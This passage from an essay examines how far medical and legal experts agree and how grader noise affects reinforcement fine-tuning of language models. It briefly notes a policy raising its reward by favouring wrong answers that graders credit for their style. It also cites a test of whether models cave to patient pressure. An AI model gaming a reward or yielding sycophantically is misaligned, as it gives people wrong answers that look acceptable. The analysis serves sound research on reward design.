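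Many projects don't have two experts who both judged every item. Krippendorff's alpha can be used with any number of experts, with missing judgments, and with verdicts on a scale. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) defines it as 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. For unordered categories with no missing judgments, alpha differs from Fleiss's kappa only by a small correction that shrinks as the amount of data grows.

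The main advantage of Krippendorff's alpha is that it can treat small disagreements as less serious than large ones. In one of Krippendorff's examples, four people assign values from 1 to 5 to 12 items, with some values missing. Alpha is 0.743 if every mismatch counts equally and 0.849 if mismatches count by the square of the distance between the values. The second approach makes more sense for rubric weights, because two physicians who choose +8 and +9 are much closer to agreement than two who choose +8 and −8.

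Alpha has the same problem with rare verdicts as kappa. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports four sets of texts in which fewer than 14% of the labels were positive. In all four, raw agreement was above 85% but alpha was below 0.45. The coders had no training, which may also have lowered their agreement.

The intraclass correlation estimates how much of the variation in numerical scores, such as ratings from 1 to 10, comes from real differences between the answers rather than from the people scoring them. Landis and Koch (1977) note in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* that kappa is its direct counterpart for categories. A kappa of 0.36 on HealthBench therefore means, roughly, that 36% of the variation in physicians' verdicts is shared and the rest is disagreement.

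### Where the cut-offs come from

Landis and Koch's paper is also the source of the usual verbal scale. On that scale, a kappa up to 0.20 is "slight", up to 0.40 "fair", up to 0.60 "moderate", up to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". HealthBench's kappa of 0.36 would be "fair", but the same rate of disagreement would give a "moderate" kappa if the verdicts were balanced.

Landis and Koch call these divisions "clearly arbitrary" and offer them as benchmarks for discussing one example, in which a neurologist in Winnipeg and another in New Orleans reviewed the same patients' records for multiple sclerosis. The Winnipeg neurologist classed 56% of 149 Winnipeg patients as certain cases, while the New Orleans neurologist classed 30% as certain. They chose the same one of four categories for only 43% of the patients, and kappa was about 0.21. The example doesn't show that a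 kappa of 0.60 separates studies that can be trusted from those that can't. Most studies in diagnostic imaging still use this scale to interpret kappa, according to *Interobserver variability studies in diagnostic imaging*.

The other common convention treats 0.8 as good and 0.67 to 0.8 as tolerable. Reidsma and Carletta, in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, trace it to a 1980 comment by Krippendorff about content analysis, in which researchers sort texts into categories and count them. He noticed that correlations between two hand-coded variables tended not to be statistically significant when reliability was below 0.8. That is a sensible reason for content analysts to want 0.8, but Reidsma and Carletta call the rule irrelevant to training classifiers, because a learning system can ignore random errors and still learn systematic ones.

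Later work uses these thresholds anyway. *LLM Teacher-Student Framework for Text Classification With No Manually Annotated Data* (2024) uses 0.667 as the minimum acceptable agreement for labels on news stories. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), in its advice to developers, describes values above 0.6 as generally considered acceptable and values above 0.8 as strong.

None of these works derives a cut-off for a training reward. A developer who requires a kappa of 0.8 is using a threshold that was developed for counting newspaper articles. According to the University of York's *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, what counts as good agreement depends on what the assessment is for. A cut-off for rewards would have to be based on how much a given level of disagreement changes what the policy learns, which no one has yet worked out.

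### Leniency, case-by-case differences and second looks

Two projects with the same kappa can have different problems. If one physician rates three answers 4, 6 and 8, and another rates them 5, 7 and 9, their percentage agreement is 0, even though the second physician is always exactly one point more generous. One version of the intraclass correlation ignores constant differences and would be 1 here, while another counts them and would be about 0.89. GRPO would also ignore the one-point difference, because it compares each score with the group's average.

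Now suppose the second physician gives 8, 6 and 4. Her average rating is the same as the first physician's, but she prefers the answer he likes least. Training on her ratings would push the policy in the opposite direction from training on his.

Borgohain and Mariathas take their terms for the differences between graders from *Noise*, a book by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein. Level noise comes from some graders being consistently more lenient or strict than others, and pattern noise comes from differences between graders that vary from case to case. Leniency accounts for only 2.4% of the variation in HealthBench's verdicts, so replacing the strictest or most lenient physicians would barely improve agreement.

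Borgohain and Mariathas attribute 81.8% of the variation to noise within cases, but that seems too high. Their model accounts for the physician and the criterion but not for the answer itself. It therefore counts real differences in whether answers meet a criterion as part of the 81.8%, even where the physicians agreed on them. All disagreement, including differences in leniency, makes up only about 64% of the variation according to the kappa calculation.

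Part of any disagreement between experts may come from each expert's own inconsistency. A physician who grades the same answer again a month later may change her verdict, which the same book calls occasion noise. Measuring it requires showing experts some cases twice, and *Consistency is Key* (2023) notes that language researchers rarely, if ever, report the result. In the study of news stories, alpha was 0.728 between two annotators and 0.796 between one annotator's first and second labels. If that annotator is typical, much of the disagreement between the two could come from their individual inconsistency.

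Physicians can also disagree with their own earlier judgments. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists looked again at breast biopsies with atypia, a borderline abnormality, and repeated their own earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time. No physician in HealthBench graded the same case twice, so nobody can tell how many of the disagreements between its physicians reflect a real difference of opinion and how many reflect inconsistency. Discussion might settle a difference of opinion, but if a physician is inconsistent, it may be enough to have them grade the case several times and take the average.

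### Reliability and validity

These statistics measure reliability, which is whether a second judgement gives the same verdict as the first. They do not measure validity, which is whether the verdict is right. *Measuring Validity and Reliability of Human Ratings* (Unofficial Google Data Science, 2023) gives the example of someone who tries to measure height with bathroom scales. Stepping on them repeatedly makes the reading more reliable, but the scales still measure weight.

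Low reliability casts doubt on validity, since two experts who give opposite verdicts on the same yes-or-no question can't both be right. High reliability is much weaker evidence of validity, because two observers may share the same prejudice and both be wrong, as Artstein and Poesio point out. Two physicians who learned the same outdated dose at medical school would agree whenever they graded an answer that recommends it. To find their mistake, a developer would need evidence from another source, such as a clinical trial or records of patient outcomes.

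## How far physicians and lawyers agree

Physicians have measured disagreement within their profession for decades, mostly to find out how far patients can rely on a diagnosis. Lawyers have done this much less, and mainly for the routine job of sorting documents for litigation. In both professions, agreement ranges from almost perfect to barely better than chance, and it seems to depend more on the question the experts are answering than on their experience.

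### Breast biopsies

In the Breast Pathology (B-Path) study, 115 pathologists from eight American states each diagnosed 60 breast biopsies, working alone from one slide per biopsy. Their diagnoses matched the reference diagnoses from three specialists in 75.3% of the 6,900 readings, but in only 48% of the readings where the reference diagnosis was atypia. The pathologists gave a milder diagnosis in 35% of those atypia readings and a more serious one in 17%.

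In a follow-up, 49 pathologists read the same slides again at least nine months later. Together, the two studies give three agreement rates for each diagnosis. In the table, DCIS stands for ductal carcinoma in situ, in which the abnormal cells are still confined to a milk duct.

| Diagnosis | Pathologist and specialists | Two pathologists | Same pathologist, two readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign without atypia | 87% | 77% | 84% |
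| Atypia | 48% | 43% | 53% |
| DCIS | 84% | 79% | 84% |
| Invasive cancer | 96% | 89% | 92% |

Pathologists agreed with their own earlier judgments only three to ten points more often than they agreed with each other, which suggests that much of the disagreement between them comes from each pathologist's own inconsistency.

Experience helped a little. Pathologists who saw at least 20 breast cases a week matched the reference 80% of the time, compared with 72% for those who saw fewer than five. But even the three internationally known breast pathology specialists all agreed on only 75% of the cases before they met to discuss them.

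The overall figure also depends on which cases the researchers chose. They deliberately included far more atypia and DCIS than a pathologist would normally see. The ASCO Post's *Some Diagnostic Variability in Interpreting Breast Biopsy Slides* describes a later analysis in which Joann Elmore and colleagues reweighted the results to match the mix of diagnoses among women in their fifties. With that mix, the specialists would confirm 92.3% of diagnoses, because most biopsies are benign and pathologists rarely disagree about those. But they would confirm fewer than two in five atypia diagnoses, downgrading 53.6% and upgrading 8.6%.

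A developer who chooses cases for training faces the same trade-off. Easy cases raise the agreement rate, but a model that already gets them right learns little from them. If the developer drops the easy cases, the agreement rate on the rest will probably be closer to 75% than to 92%, or lower still if many are borderline. In practice, a pathologist can do better than these figures suggest by looking at more slides, using special stains or asking a colleague.

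### Psychiatric interviews

Psychiatrists rely heavily on what patients tell them. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (2013) reports how reliably clinicians at 11 academic centres applied the criteria for the fifth edition of the American manual of mental disorders. Two clinicians interviewed each patient on separate occasions, in their usual way and without knowing about any earlier diagnosis. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was at least 0.40 for 14 of the 23 diagnoses with enough patients, between 0.20 and 0.39 for six, and below 0.20 for three.

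Kappa was 0.78 for major neurocognitive disorder, which includes dementia, and 0.67 for post-traumatic stress disorder. For major depression, one of the most common diagnoses in psychiatry, it was only 0.28. At the Houston site, where kappa for depression was 0.25, clinicians diagnosed it in about 36% of patients. Those two numbers imply that when one clinician diagnosed depression, the other did so only about 52% of the time:

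0.36 + 0.25 × (1 − 0.36) = 0.52

Agreement also varied a lot between hospitals. Kappa for borderline personality disorder was 0.75 in Toronto and 0.34 in Houston, and for bipolar I disorder it was 0.73 at the Mayo Clinic and 0.27 in San Antonio. A developer who relies on a figure from one hospital could therefore badly misjudge how well psychiatrists at another agree.

These kappas probably understate how well psychiatrists would agree about a written case. A patient may mention a symptom in one interview and not in the other, so both clinicians could be right about what they heard. In some trials for the previous edition of the manual, both clinicians watched the same recorded interview. Graders who read the same case history are in a position more like that one, and OpenAI also says experts should see only what the model sees.

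### Diagnosis codes

In *Reliability of diagnostic coding in intensive care patients*, Misset, Nakache and colleagues (2008) found very low agreement among French physicians assigning diagnosis codes. This task looks more mechanical than making a diagnosis, and OpenAI lists it as an example of one suitable for reinforcement fine-tuning. The researchers sent each of 100 intensive care records to two senior physicians at other hospitals, who had trained in the national coding guidelines, and compared their codes with those of the physician who had treated the patient.

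Both outside physicians included the treating physician's main diagnosis anywhere in their lists in 34% of cases, only one did in 35%, and neither did in 31%. All three physicians chose the same code only 18% of the time, and overall kappa was 0.26. If one physician's list were the reference answer and another's were scored against it with F1, the score would average somewhere between 0.3 and 0.5, depending on how the paper counted shared codes, so a policy could code as well as a senior physician and still get a reward that low.

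The treating physician knew the patient, which may explain part of the difference, but it can't explain why the two outside physicians, who read the same record, also disagreed. Their kappa was 0.82 for coma but 0.42 for acute respiratory failure, the most common code. A record was 1,000 or 2,000 words long and often described several failing organs, so the physicians had to decide which problems to code as well as what to call them.

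In *Developing and testing a framework for coding general practitioners' free-text diagnoses*, two raters assigned codes to diagnoses that family doctors had already written down. Kappa was at least 0.81 for 69 of the 105 codes and between 0.61 and 0.81 for another 28. For high blood pressure it was 0.97, whereas in intensive care the treating physician and the two outside coders had kappas of 0.52 and 0.26 for the same condition. Experts can agree almost completely on how to code a diagnosis when someone else has already made it.

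### Physicians grading written answers

Physicians who grade with a rubric have to agree about a written answer rather than a patient, and sometimes they agree almost perfectly. For *SycoEval-EM* (2026), two physicians read 95 simulated emergency care conversations and judged whether the model had given in to pressure from the patient. One found that it had in 43 conversations and the other in 42. Their kappa was 0.936, which means they disagreed about only three conversations.

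Physicians can disagree even on a yes-or-no question. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025) reports a single-physician baseline kappa of 0.67 for judging whether a clinical summary contained a particular fact. The confidence interval was wide, from 0.49 to 0.83, but the result is plausible. If the required fact is that a patient's kidney function has returned to normal, physicians may disagree about whether "kidneys recovering" is close enough.

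Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, collected 9,217 scores that 11 physicians had given to answers from other clinicians and AI models. Agreement between physicians varied widely across five tasks:

| Task | Agreement between physicians |
|---|---|
| Managing patients in the Grey Matters cases | 95% |
| Diagnosing case-conference patients from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 92% |
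| Diagnosing real emergency patients | 88% |
| Reasoning through the journal's Healer teaching cases | 77% |
| Reasoning through the Landmark Diagnostic Cases | 67% |

These percentages don't establish that physicians agree more about treatment than about diagnosis. The Landmark cases have a 19-point rubric, and a longer scale gives graders more ways to differ. The percentages also aren't corrected for chance, and Buckley and colleagues note that physicians' scores in this kind of work can be heavily skewed towards the top.

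Broad ratings of quality produce much less agreement. In *MedHELM* (2025), a collection of medical tests for language models, clinicians rated answers to patients' questions and AI-written clinical notes on three scales. The researchers averaged the three ratings and adjusted for how strict each clinician generally was. According to Borgohain and Mariathas, the intraclass correlation between clinicians was still only 0.43.

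Even that figure flatters the individual clinician, because the formula in *MedHELM* estimates the reliability of two clinicians' average rating. The usual conversion for a single clinician gives:

0.43 / (2 − 0.43) = 0.27

Only about a quarter of the variation in one clinician's ratings would then reflect differences between answers that another clinician would also see. This conversion is approximate because 0.43 is an average over many pairs of clinicians. Single physicians agreed somewhat better in HealthBench, with a kappa of 0.36 to 0.38. This may be because they judged one criterion at a time, but the two projects also used different answers and physicians.

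### What divides physicians in HealthBench

Borgohain and Mariathas looked for the causes of disagreement in HealthBench's 60,896 verdicts, which cover 29,511 cases. They attribute 15.8% of the variation to the criterion and 2.4% to physicians' leniency, and the other 81.8% remains within cases.

The 15.8% means that answers meet some criteria much more often than others. It doesn't measure disagreement, because graders can agree on which answers meet a criterion even when few do. When Borgohain and Mariathas analysed disagreement itself, the criterion explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of it, depending on the method.

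Most of the other explanations tested also failed to account for the disagreement. Physicians disagreed about as often on cases that seemed to fall within their own specialty as on other cases. None of the 300 comparisons between pairs of specialties showed a reliable difference. Removing the votes of seven physicians with unusual grading patterns reduced the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points. Criteria that asked for a value judgement, such as whether advice was appropriate, produced more disagreement than factual ones, but the wording and length of the text together explained only about 1% of the disagreement. A statistical model that used the meaning of the whole text did no better than chance at predicting which cases would divide physicians.

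The quality of the answer predicted disagreement better. Physicians disagreed on 38.5% of cases involving answers that usually failed, but on only 1.9% of those involving answers that nearly always passed. Some of this pattern is automatic, because Borgohain and Mariathas measured quality with the same verdicts they used to measure disagreement. When they left out the case they were trying to predict, quality still explained about 3% of the disagreement. Physicians seem to agree about clearly good and clearly bad answers and disagree about the ones in between.

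The most useful result concerns missing information. For part of HealthBench, physicians had separately labelled conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained:

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Physicians disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Only medical uncertainty that more information wouldn't resolve | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |

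Missing context and ambiguous wording together multiplied the odds of disagreement between physicians by 2.55, while recognised medical uncertainty made almost no difference. Missing context had a smaller effect when measured with separate labels that covered only context. Physicians disagreed on 35.3% of cases with too little context and 25.8% of cases with enough, an odds ratio of 1.56.

For example, a user might ask whether ibuprofen is safe with "my blood pressure pill" without naming the pill. One physician might accept an answer that covers the common types, while another might fail it for not asking which one the user takes. They would have less to disagree about if the question named the drug.

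The result for medical uncertainty is more surprising, but I think it supports a narrower conclusion than it first appears to, because the physicians were judging whether an answer met a criterion, not which treatment was best. Two physicians with opposite views on a disputed screening test could still agree that an answer had explained the dispute. Consistent with this, criteria about expressing uncertainty had the lowest disagreement rate of any group, 19.2%, while those about asking for context had the highest, 30.0%. If the same physicians had to supply one reference answer about whether to order the test, they would probably disagree because of the medical uncertainty.

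The comparison also doesn't show that missing information causes the disagreement. Conversations with missing context may be graded on different criteria, such as whether the answer asked the right question, and those criteria may be harder to judge. Borgohain and Mariathas don't adjust for this in the published comparison. The labels explain only 3.4% of the disagreement, so supplying the missing details would probably leave most of it in place.

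The way OpenAI collected the verdicts also limits the analysis. Nearly every case had only two graders, and there were no repeat gradings, so when two physicians disagreed, nobody can tell whether one held an unusual view, the profession is evenly divided, or one was inconsistent. Borgohain and Mariathas also had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases that person graded, so they could have missed a real benefit from matching physicians to their own field.

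The paper misleadingly describes *MedHELM*'s 0.43 as much higher than its own 2.4%, as though both measured agreement. The 0.43 measures how far clinicians' ratings move together, so a low value is bad, while the 2.4% measures how much physicians differ in leniency, so a low value is good.

### Lawyers reviewing documents and contracts

The best-known measurements in law come from document review, in which lawyers read a company's files to find those that the other side or the government has requested. *Document Categorization in Legal Electronic Discovery* (Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot, 2010) started with a review that 225 lawyers had carried out for the US Department of Justice. Two new teams independently reviewed a sample of 5,000 of the documents. One team agreed with the original decisions on about 76% of the sample and the other on about 72%, and the two teams agreed with each other on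 about 70%.

As with HealthBench, chance accounts for much of this agreement. One new team marked about 24% of the documents as relevant and the other about 29%. Two teams choosing at random at those rates would agree 61% of the time, so kappa is about 0.24. Both new teams marked 28% of the documents that at least one of them marked as relevant. Agreement on this task, which many law firms give to junior staff, is roughly as poor as agreement on depression or intensive-care codes.

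The Legal Track of the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of American government-run tests of search technology, studied document review from 2006. In some of its exercises, one senior lawyer for each topic made the final decision on which documents were relevant. In *Inconsistent Responsiveness Determination in Document Review* (2012), Grossman and Cormack re-examined documents from the 2009 exercise on which reviewers' decisions had conflicted with the final ones. They concluded that most of the conflicts were plain mistakes and that few involved a close question. Other lawyers might consider more of the questions close, since that is a matter of judgement. But if Grossman and Cormack are broadly right, low agreement in document review comes more from careless reading than from unclear law.

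Even good figures for document review would be weak evidence of how far lawyers agree on which passages in case law are useful. Finding such passages is another of OpenAI's suggested uses. A reviewer can often tell from the words of an email whether it concerns a particular merger. To judge a passage from a court's opinion, a lawyer has to decide whether the reasoning supports her argument, whether it was essential to the decision and whether a later court would follow it. Two lawyers could agree on what the passage means and disagree on any of those points.

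Lawyers can agree closely when they have a fixed list of things to look for. Lippi and colleagues (2019) built *CLAUDETTE*, a system that detects potentially unfair clauses in online terms of service. Two people labelled ten of these contracts using the same guidelines, with a kappa of about 0.87. As with the family doctors' diagnoses, the guidelines had already settled many of the difficult questions. CUAD, the larger collection of commercial contracts that Harvey used, is less helpful for measuring agreement because its annotators checked and corrected one another's labels. This made the labels more accurate, but they no longer record independent opinions.

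There is even less evidence about longer legal work. The high approval rate for PRBench's criteria doesn't measure how often two lawyers would give an answer the same marks. In OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025), which comes closer to real practice, professionals from 44 occupations, including lawyers, compared finished pieces of work without knowing whether a person or a model had produced them. Two experts agreed on which was better about 71% of the time, compared with about half the time by chance. But this figure combines all the occupations, so agreement between lawyers could be considerably higher or lower.

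No study seems to have had several lawyers independently grade thousands of AI answers against the same criteria, as HealthBench did with physicians. Nor does any study seem to have tested how often lawyers would give the same advice nine months later, as the B-Path follow-up did with pathologists' diagnoses. A developer who wants to know whether lawyers agree on a task like Harvey's contract memos will probably have to measure it.

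### Why legal disagreement is different

When two physicians disagree about whether a patient has pneumonia or a blood clot in the lung, a scan may settle the question. The course of the illness or an operation can also show later who was right. Some diagnoses, including atypia and depression, can't be checked this way, but medicine has enough of these checks that a developer can often replace a disputed opinion with later evidence about the patient's condition.

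Legal advice rarely gets such a clear test. Most disputes settle before a judge decides them, and many contracts never lead to a dispute. Even a court's decision may not show which lawyer gave better advice. A lawyer who told her client he had a 70% chance of winning wasn't necessarily wrong if he lost, and a different judge might have ruled for him.

Some legal disagreements disappear once the prompt names the jurisdiction. California refuses to enforce almost all clauses that stop an employee like the engineer in the earlier example from joining a competitor, while many other US states enforce those they consider reasonable.

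Graders also need to know whom the lawyer represents. The employer's lawyer may recommend a broad clause because it could discourage the engineer from leaving, even if a court might later narrow it. The engineer's lawyer would object to the same clause. A criterion that rewards a memo for recommending the broad clause therefore makes sense only if the client is the employer.

Naming the client may not be enough to make lawyers' predictions agree, because taking a side can change how people read the evidence. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995) gave students the file of a lawsuit over a motorcycle accident and asked them to predict what a judge would award. Students told before reading the file that they would represent the injured rider predicted about $18,600 more than those told they would represent the other driver. When students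 learned their side only after reading, the gap was about $6,900. Practising lawyers may be better at setting their role aside, but the experiment gives developers a reason to have experts read a case before telling them which side they are on, at least when they are predicting what a court would do.

Vague legal standards are harder to deal with. The law often requires people to act "reasonably" or to give notice within a "reasonable" time, and no further fact about the case can establish an exact limit. If a supplier waits 12 days to report a defect, two lawyers who know the same facts, client and earlier decisions may still disagree about whether the delay was reasonable. Legislators often choose such words deliberately, because they can't foresee every situation and want judges to decide later.

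Philosophers of law disagree about whether cases like this have a right answer. H. L. A. Hart argued in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that a legal rule has a core of clear cases surrounded by cases that its wording doesn't settle. A rule against vehicles in a park clearly bans an ordinary car, but may or may not ban a toy one. Hart thought that a judge in an unsettled case has to make a choice, which creates new law. Ronald Dworkin argued that judges are still bound by the principles behind the rules. One of his examples was an 1889 New York case in which the court refused to let a young man inherit from the grandfather he had murdered, although the law on wills contained no such exception. Dworkin believed that even hard cases almost always have one right answer, whether or not lawyers can agree on it. If Hart was right, a reference answer to a hard case reflects somebody's choice, and experts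 who would have chosen differently haven't made a mistake. Dworkin's view implies that some of them have, but the developer has no independent way to find out which.

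## Why reinforcement fine-tuning is said to need agreement

OpenAI warns that without consistent agreement between experts, "grading signals become noisy" and reinforcement fine-tuning works less well. The argument behind the warning has four steps:

1. Training compares answers to the same prompt, so the reward has to rank those answers consistently.
2. When experts disagree, the ranking depends on which expert supplied the judgement.
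3. An inconsistent ranking weakens learning or sends it in the wrong direction.
4. Developers should therefore train only on tasks where experts agree.

GRPO can tolerate some inconsistency in a grader's rankings. It learns only from differences within a group, but the policy moves by the sum of thousands of small updates, so no single comparison has to be right. In the group scored 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1, the best answer had an advantage of +1.41. If the grader reversed the whole ranking one time in five, that answer's average advantage would be 0.8 × 1.41 − 0.2 × 1.41, or about +0.85, so training would still favour it, but more weakly.

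It is less certain that disagreement between experts makes the reward inconsistent. If a different physician scored each answer, the verdicts would vary and their errors could average out. But physicians usually settle a reference answer or a rubric before training, and the grader applies it in every pass. If one physician would have written "pneumonia" and another "pulmonary embolism", whichever diagnosis went into the dataset earns full marks every time, so the reward is consistent even if that diagnosis is wrong.

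Much of the dispute about the rule depends on whether a project's errors change from one score to the next or are in a fixed reference answer. In theory, only the first kind is fairly harmless.

### Why a noisy grader can still teach

Suppose a grader credits correct answers at one fixed rate and wrong answers at another. Its discrimination, J, is the rate for correct answers minus the rate for wrong ones. If π is the share of the policy's answers that are correct, then:

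expected reward = rate for correct × π + rate for wrong × (1 − π)

expected reward = rate for wrong + J × π

If a grader credits 80% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, J, the difference between the two rates, is 0.6. A policy that is right half the time then gets an average reward of 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.50. If it becomes right 60% of the time, its average reward rises to 0.56, compared with 0.60 under a perfect grader. The increase is smaller, but it still comes from being right more often. With any positive J, a policy that is right more often earns a higher average reward, provided the two rates are fixed. If some wrong answers earn credit more easily than others, for example because of their style, the policy can also raise its score by producing more of those answers.

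*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) models how this affects GRPO. In the model, the average advantage of correct answers exceeds that of wrong answers by J divided by the standard deviation of the scores. When J is positive, the share of wrong answers shrinks toward zero. When J is zero, the policy drifts, and when J is negative, the wrong answers take over. Noise that leaves J positive therefore changes how fast the policy learns but not where it ends up.

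Developers run only a limited number of passes, though, so a policy that learns more slowly will usually be worse when training stops. The result also leaves out the usual penalty for drifting far from the starting model. When Rad and colleagues include it, the policy settles where the effect of the penalty balances that of the reward. A smaller J weakens the effect of the reward, so the policy settles at a lower accuracy, and more training won't raise it.

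### From kappa to J

Developers can measure agreement between experts without knowing which answers are correct, but J requires that knowledge. A simple model connects the two. Suppose two experts have the same J and make their mistakes independently. The only thing that makes their verdicts move together is then whether the answer is correct, and the covariance of the verdicts (a measure of how far they vary together) is J² × π(1 − π). Kappa divides this by the variance of one expert's verdicts, p(1 − p), where p is the share of answers the expert credits:

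kappa = J² × π(1 − π) / (p(1 − p))

In the balanced case, half of the answers are correct and the experts credit half, so kappa equals J squared. The HealthBench physicians' kappa of 0.36 would then correspond to a J of 0.6, or a 20% error rate for each physician. Counting agreements directly gives the same result, since two people who each err 20% of the time agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of answers, which is 36% of the way from chance agreement (50%) to perfect agreement.

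| Kappa, balanced case | J | Errors by each expert |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.45 | 28% |
| 0.36 | 0.60 | 20% |
| 0.60 | 0.77 | 11% |
| 0.80 | 0.89 | 5% |

Because of the square, experts who are individually quite informative can have a kappa that looks poor. In training, GRPO rescales every group's scores to the same spread, and kappa is the share of the variance in those scores that comes from whether the answers are correct. At a kappa of 0.36 in the balanced case, the average push toward correct answers is 60% as strong as it would be with error-free scores, while the random scatter in the updates stays about as large. Matching the ratio of push to scatter that error-free scores would give takes about 2.8 (1/0.36) times as many scored answers.

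HealthBench isn't balanced: its physicians marked 77% of criteria as met, though the true share is unknown. If the true share were 60%, a kappa of 0.36 would imply a J of about 0.52, and physicians would wrongly mark 46% of unmet criteria as met. If it were 90%, the same kappa would imply a J of about 0.84, and they would wrongly mark about 1% of unmet criteria as met. Graders with very different error rates can therefore have the same kappa.

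The formula also assumes that the experts make mistakes independently. Shared errors raise kappa while lowering J. Because the formula squares J, a kappa of 0.36 is compatible with a J of −0.6, which would mean that both experts are wrong more often than right.

Some legal questions may have no correct answer, so J could not be calculated for them. A developer could define "correct" as what most qualified lawyers would accept, and the algebra would still work. But the reward would then teach the policy to predict the majority view.

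### Why a small set of reference answers is riskier

These formulas average over many independent mistakes, but an expert dataset may contain only a few. OpenAI suggests starting with several dozen to a few hundred examples. If an expert gets 20% of reference answers wrong, a set of 30 will contain six wrong answers on average, but it has about a one in eight chance of containing nine or more.

More passes through the data don't correct these mistakes. On the affected cases, the only diagnosis that earns credit is wrong, so J is zero or negative. Training on the other cases may outweigh this if it teaches the policy general skills, such as checking a patient's medication before naming a cause. But a policy that has practised ten times on each of 30 cases can also memorise the answers, including the wrong ones.

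The damage from a wrong reference answer depends partly on which answers the policy already tends to give. If the reference answer is a rare disease that the policy never outputs, no answer earns credit, every advantage is zero, and the case only wastes computing time. If it is a common misdiagnosis that the policy already gives a third of the time, training will make that mistake more frequent.

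This is where the agreement rule helps most. Suppose two physicians independently answer 100 balanced yes-or-no questions and each get 20% wrong. They will agree on about 68, and both will be wrong on only four of those. Keeping only the questions they agree on reduces the share of wrong reference answers from 20% to about 6%. The improvement could be greater with open-ended diagnoses, because two mistaken physicians may name different diseases. The rule doesn't remove mistakes that both physicians share, and it discards about a third of the data, probably including many of the hardest cases.

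That is a good reason to have a second expert answer each question, but it doesn't justify abandoning a whole task because experts sometimes disagree. OpenAI's own advice is milder than that. It recommends rewriting the task or splitting it into clearer parts until experts agree.

### Equally good answers and lucky guesses

Even a small amount of noise matters when the answers in a group are equally good. Suppose the policy writes eight correct answers and the grader has a 20% chance of wrongly rejecting each one. A perfect grader would leave the policy unchanged, but this one will reject at least one answer about 83% of the time. If it rejects exactly one, that answer gets an advantage of −2.65 and the other seven get +0.38 each. The resulting update is as large as it would be if the rejected answer were actually wrong.

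These updates cancel out over many groups if the mistakes are random, but they still make training less steady. Kappa reflects the problem, because π(1 − π) is zero when every answer is correct. The same experts could therefore agree well on a weak policy's answers, some of which are obviously wrong, but hardly at all on a better policy's answers. A developer who checks agreement only before training could miss this drop.

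Lucky guesses also lower J. Suppose the aim is for the policy to reason soundly, and sound reasoning always leads to the right option. On a four-option question, a quarter of blind guesses succeed, so J is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 even with a perfect answer key. If 20% of the reference answers are wrong, sound reasoning is marked correct 80% of the time and guessing is still marked correct 25% of the time, so J falls to 0.55. With the same error rate, an open-ended question on which one guess in 20 succeeds would bring J back to 0.75.

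### Experiments with noise that changes from score to score

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of grading errors and concludes that the structure of the errors matters more than how often they occur. Most of the training experiments use mathematics or code, where researchers can start from a nearly perfect grader and add errors to it. These experiments offer only indirect evidence about medicine and law, but they test the formulas above.

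Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open-weight model, on 10,239 Python problems. They checked each program with real tests, then randomly flipped the results at set rates. The base model solved about 12.8% of 594 held-out problems. The table gives the model's success rate after two passes, averaged over five runs. The last column applies the kappa formula to the base model's answers.

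| J | Wrong answers credited | Correct answers rejected | Problems solved after training | Kappa of two such graders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% | 1.00 |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% | 0.27 |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% | 0.27 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% | 0.05 |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | 0.00 |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% | 0.00 |

The direction of learning matched the theory. Every positive J improved the model, a J of zero did little, and a slightly negative J destroyed nearly all of the model's ability. The grader with a J of 0.7 produced almost three-quarters of the gain from perfect grading. Yet two graders like it would agree with a kappa of only 0.27, about the same as psychiatrists diagnosing depression.

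But kappa alone didn't determine the gain. The grader that rejected 70% of correct answers would have the same kappa but produced a gain little more than half as large. It gave credit so rarely that, if all the problems were equally hard, about 73% of the groups of eight answers would have had no credited answer to learn from. Kappa is also close to zero in both of the last two rows, so it can't be used to distinguish a useless grader from a harmful one.

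At a J of 0.3, crediting wrong answers was worse than rejecting correct ones. Rad and colleagues say this fits their theory, but the result they cite concerns late training and predicts the opposite, that training should be faster with a grader that never rejects a correct answer. Their formula for the advantage gap explains the finding better. When the policy is usually wrong, a grader that credits most wrong answers produces a wide spread of scores that has little to do with correctness. Dividing by that spread shrinks the useful difference between correct and wrong answers.

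Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found smaller losses. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short programming problems and inverted the test results of every answer in a random share of the groups. Averaged over two late checks, the model scored 89.0% without noise, within one percentage point of that with up to 20% of the groups inverted, and two points lower with 30%. Its score fell substantially at 40%. The uncertainty is large because there were only 90 test problems and a few runs. At 20% noise, the confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

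Plesner and colleagues found that flipping individual answers did more damage than inverting whole groups. When they flipped all the test results of one answer in ten, the model's best score was 86.4%, compared with 89.1% when they inverted one group in ten and 90.0% with no noise. Inverting a group exactly reverses its advantages, so training still moves in the correct direction overall as long as most groups are intact. Flipping one answer mixes up the ranking inside its group. A careless mark on one answer would resemble a flipped answer, and a physician who systematically prefers the opposite treatment would resemble an inverted group.

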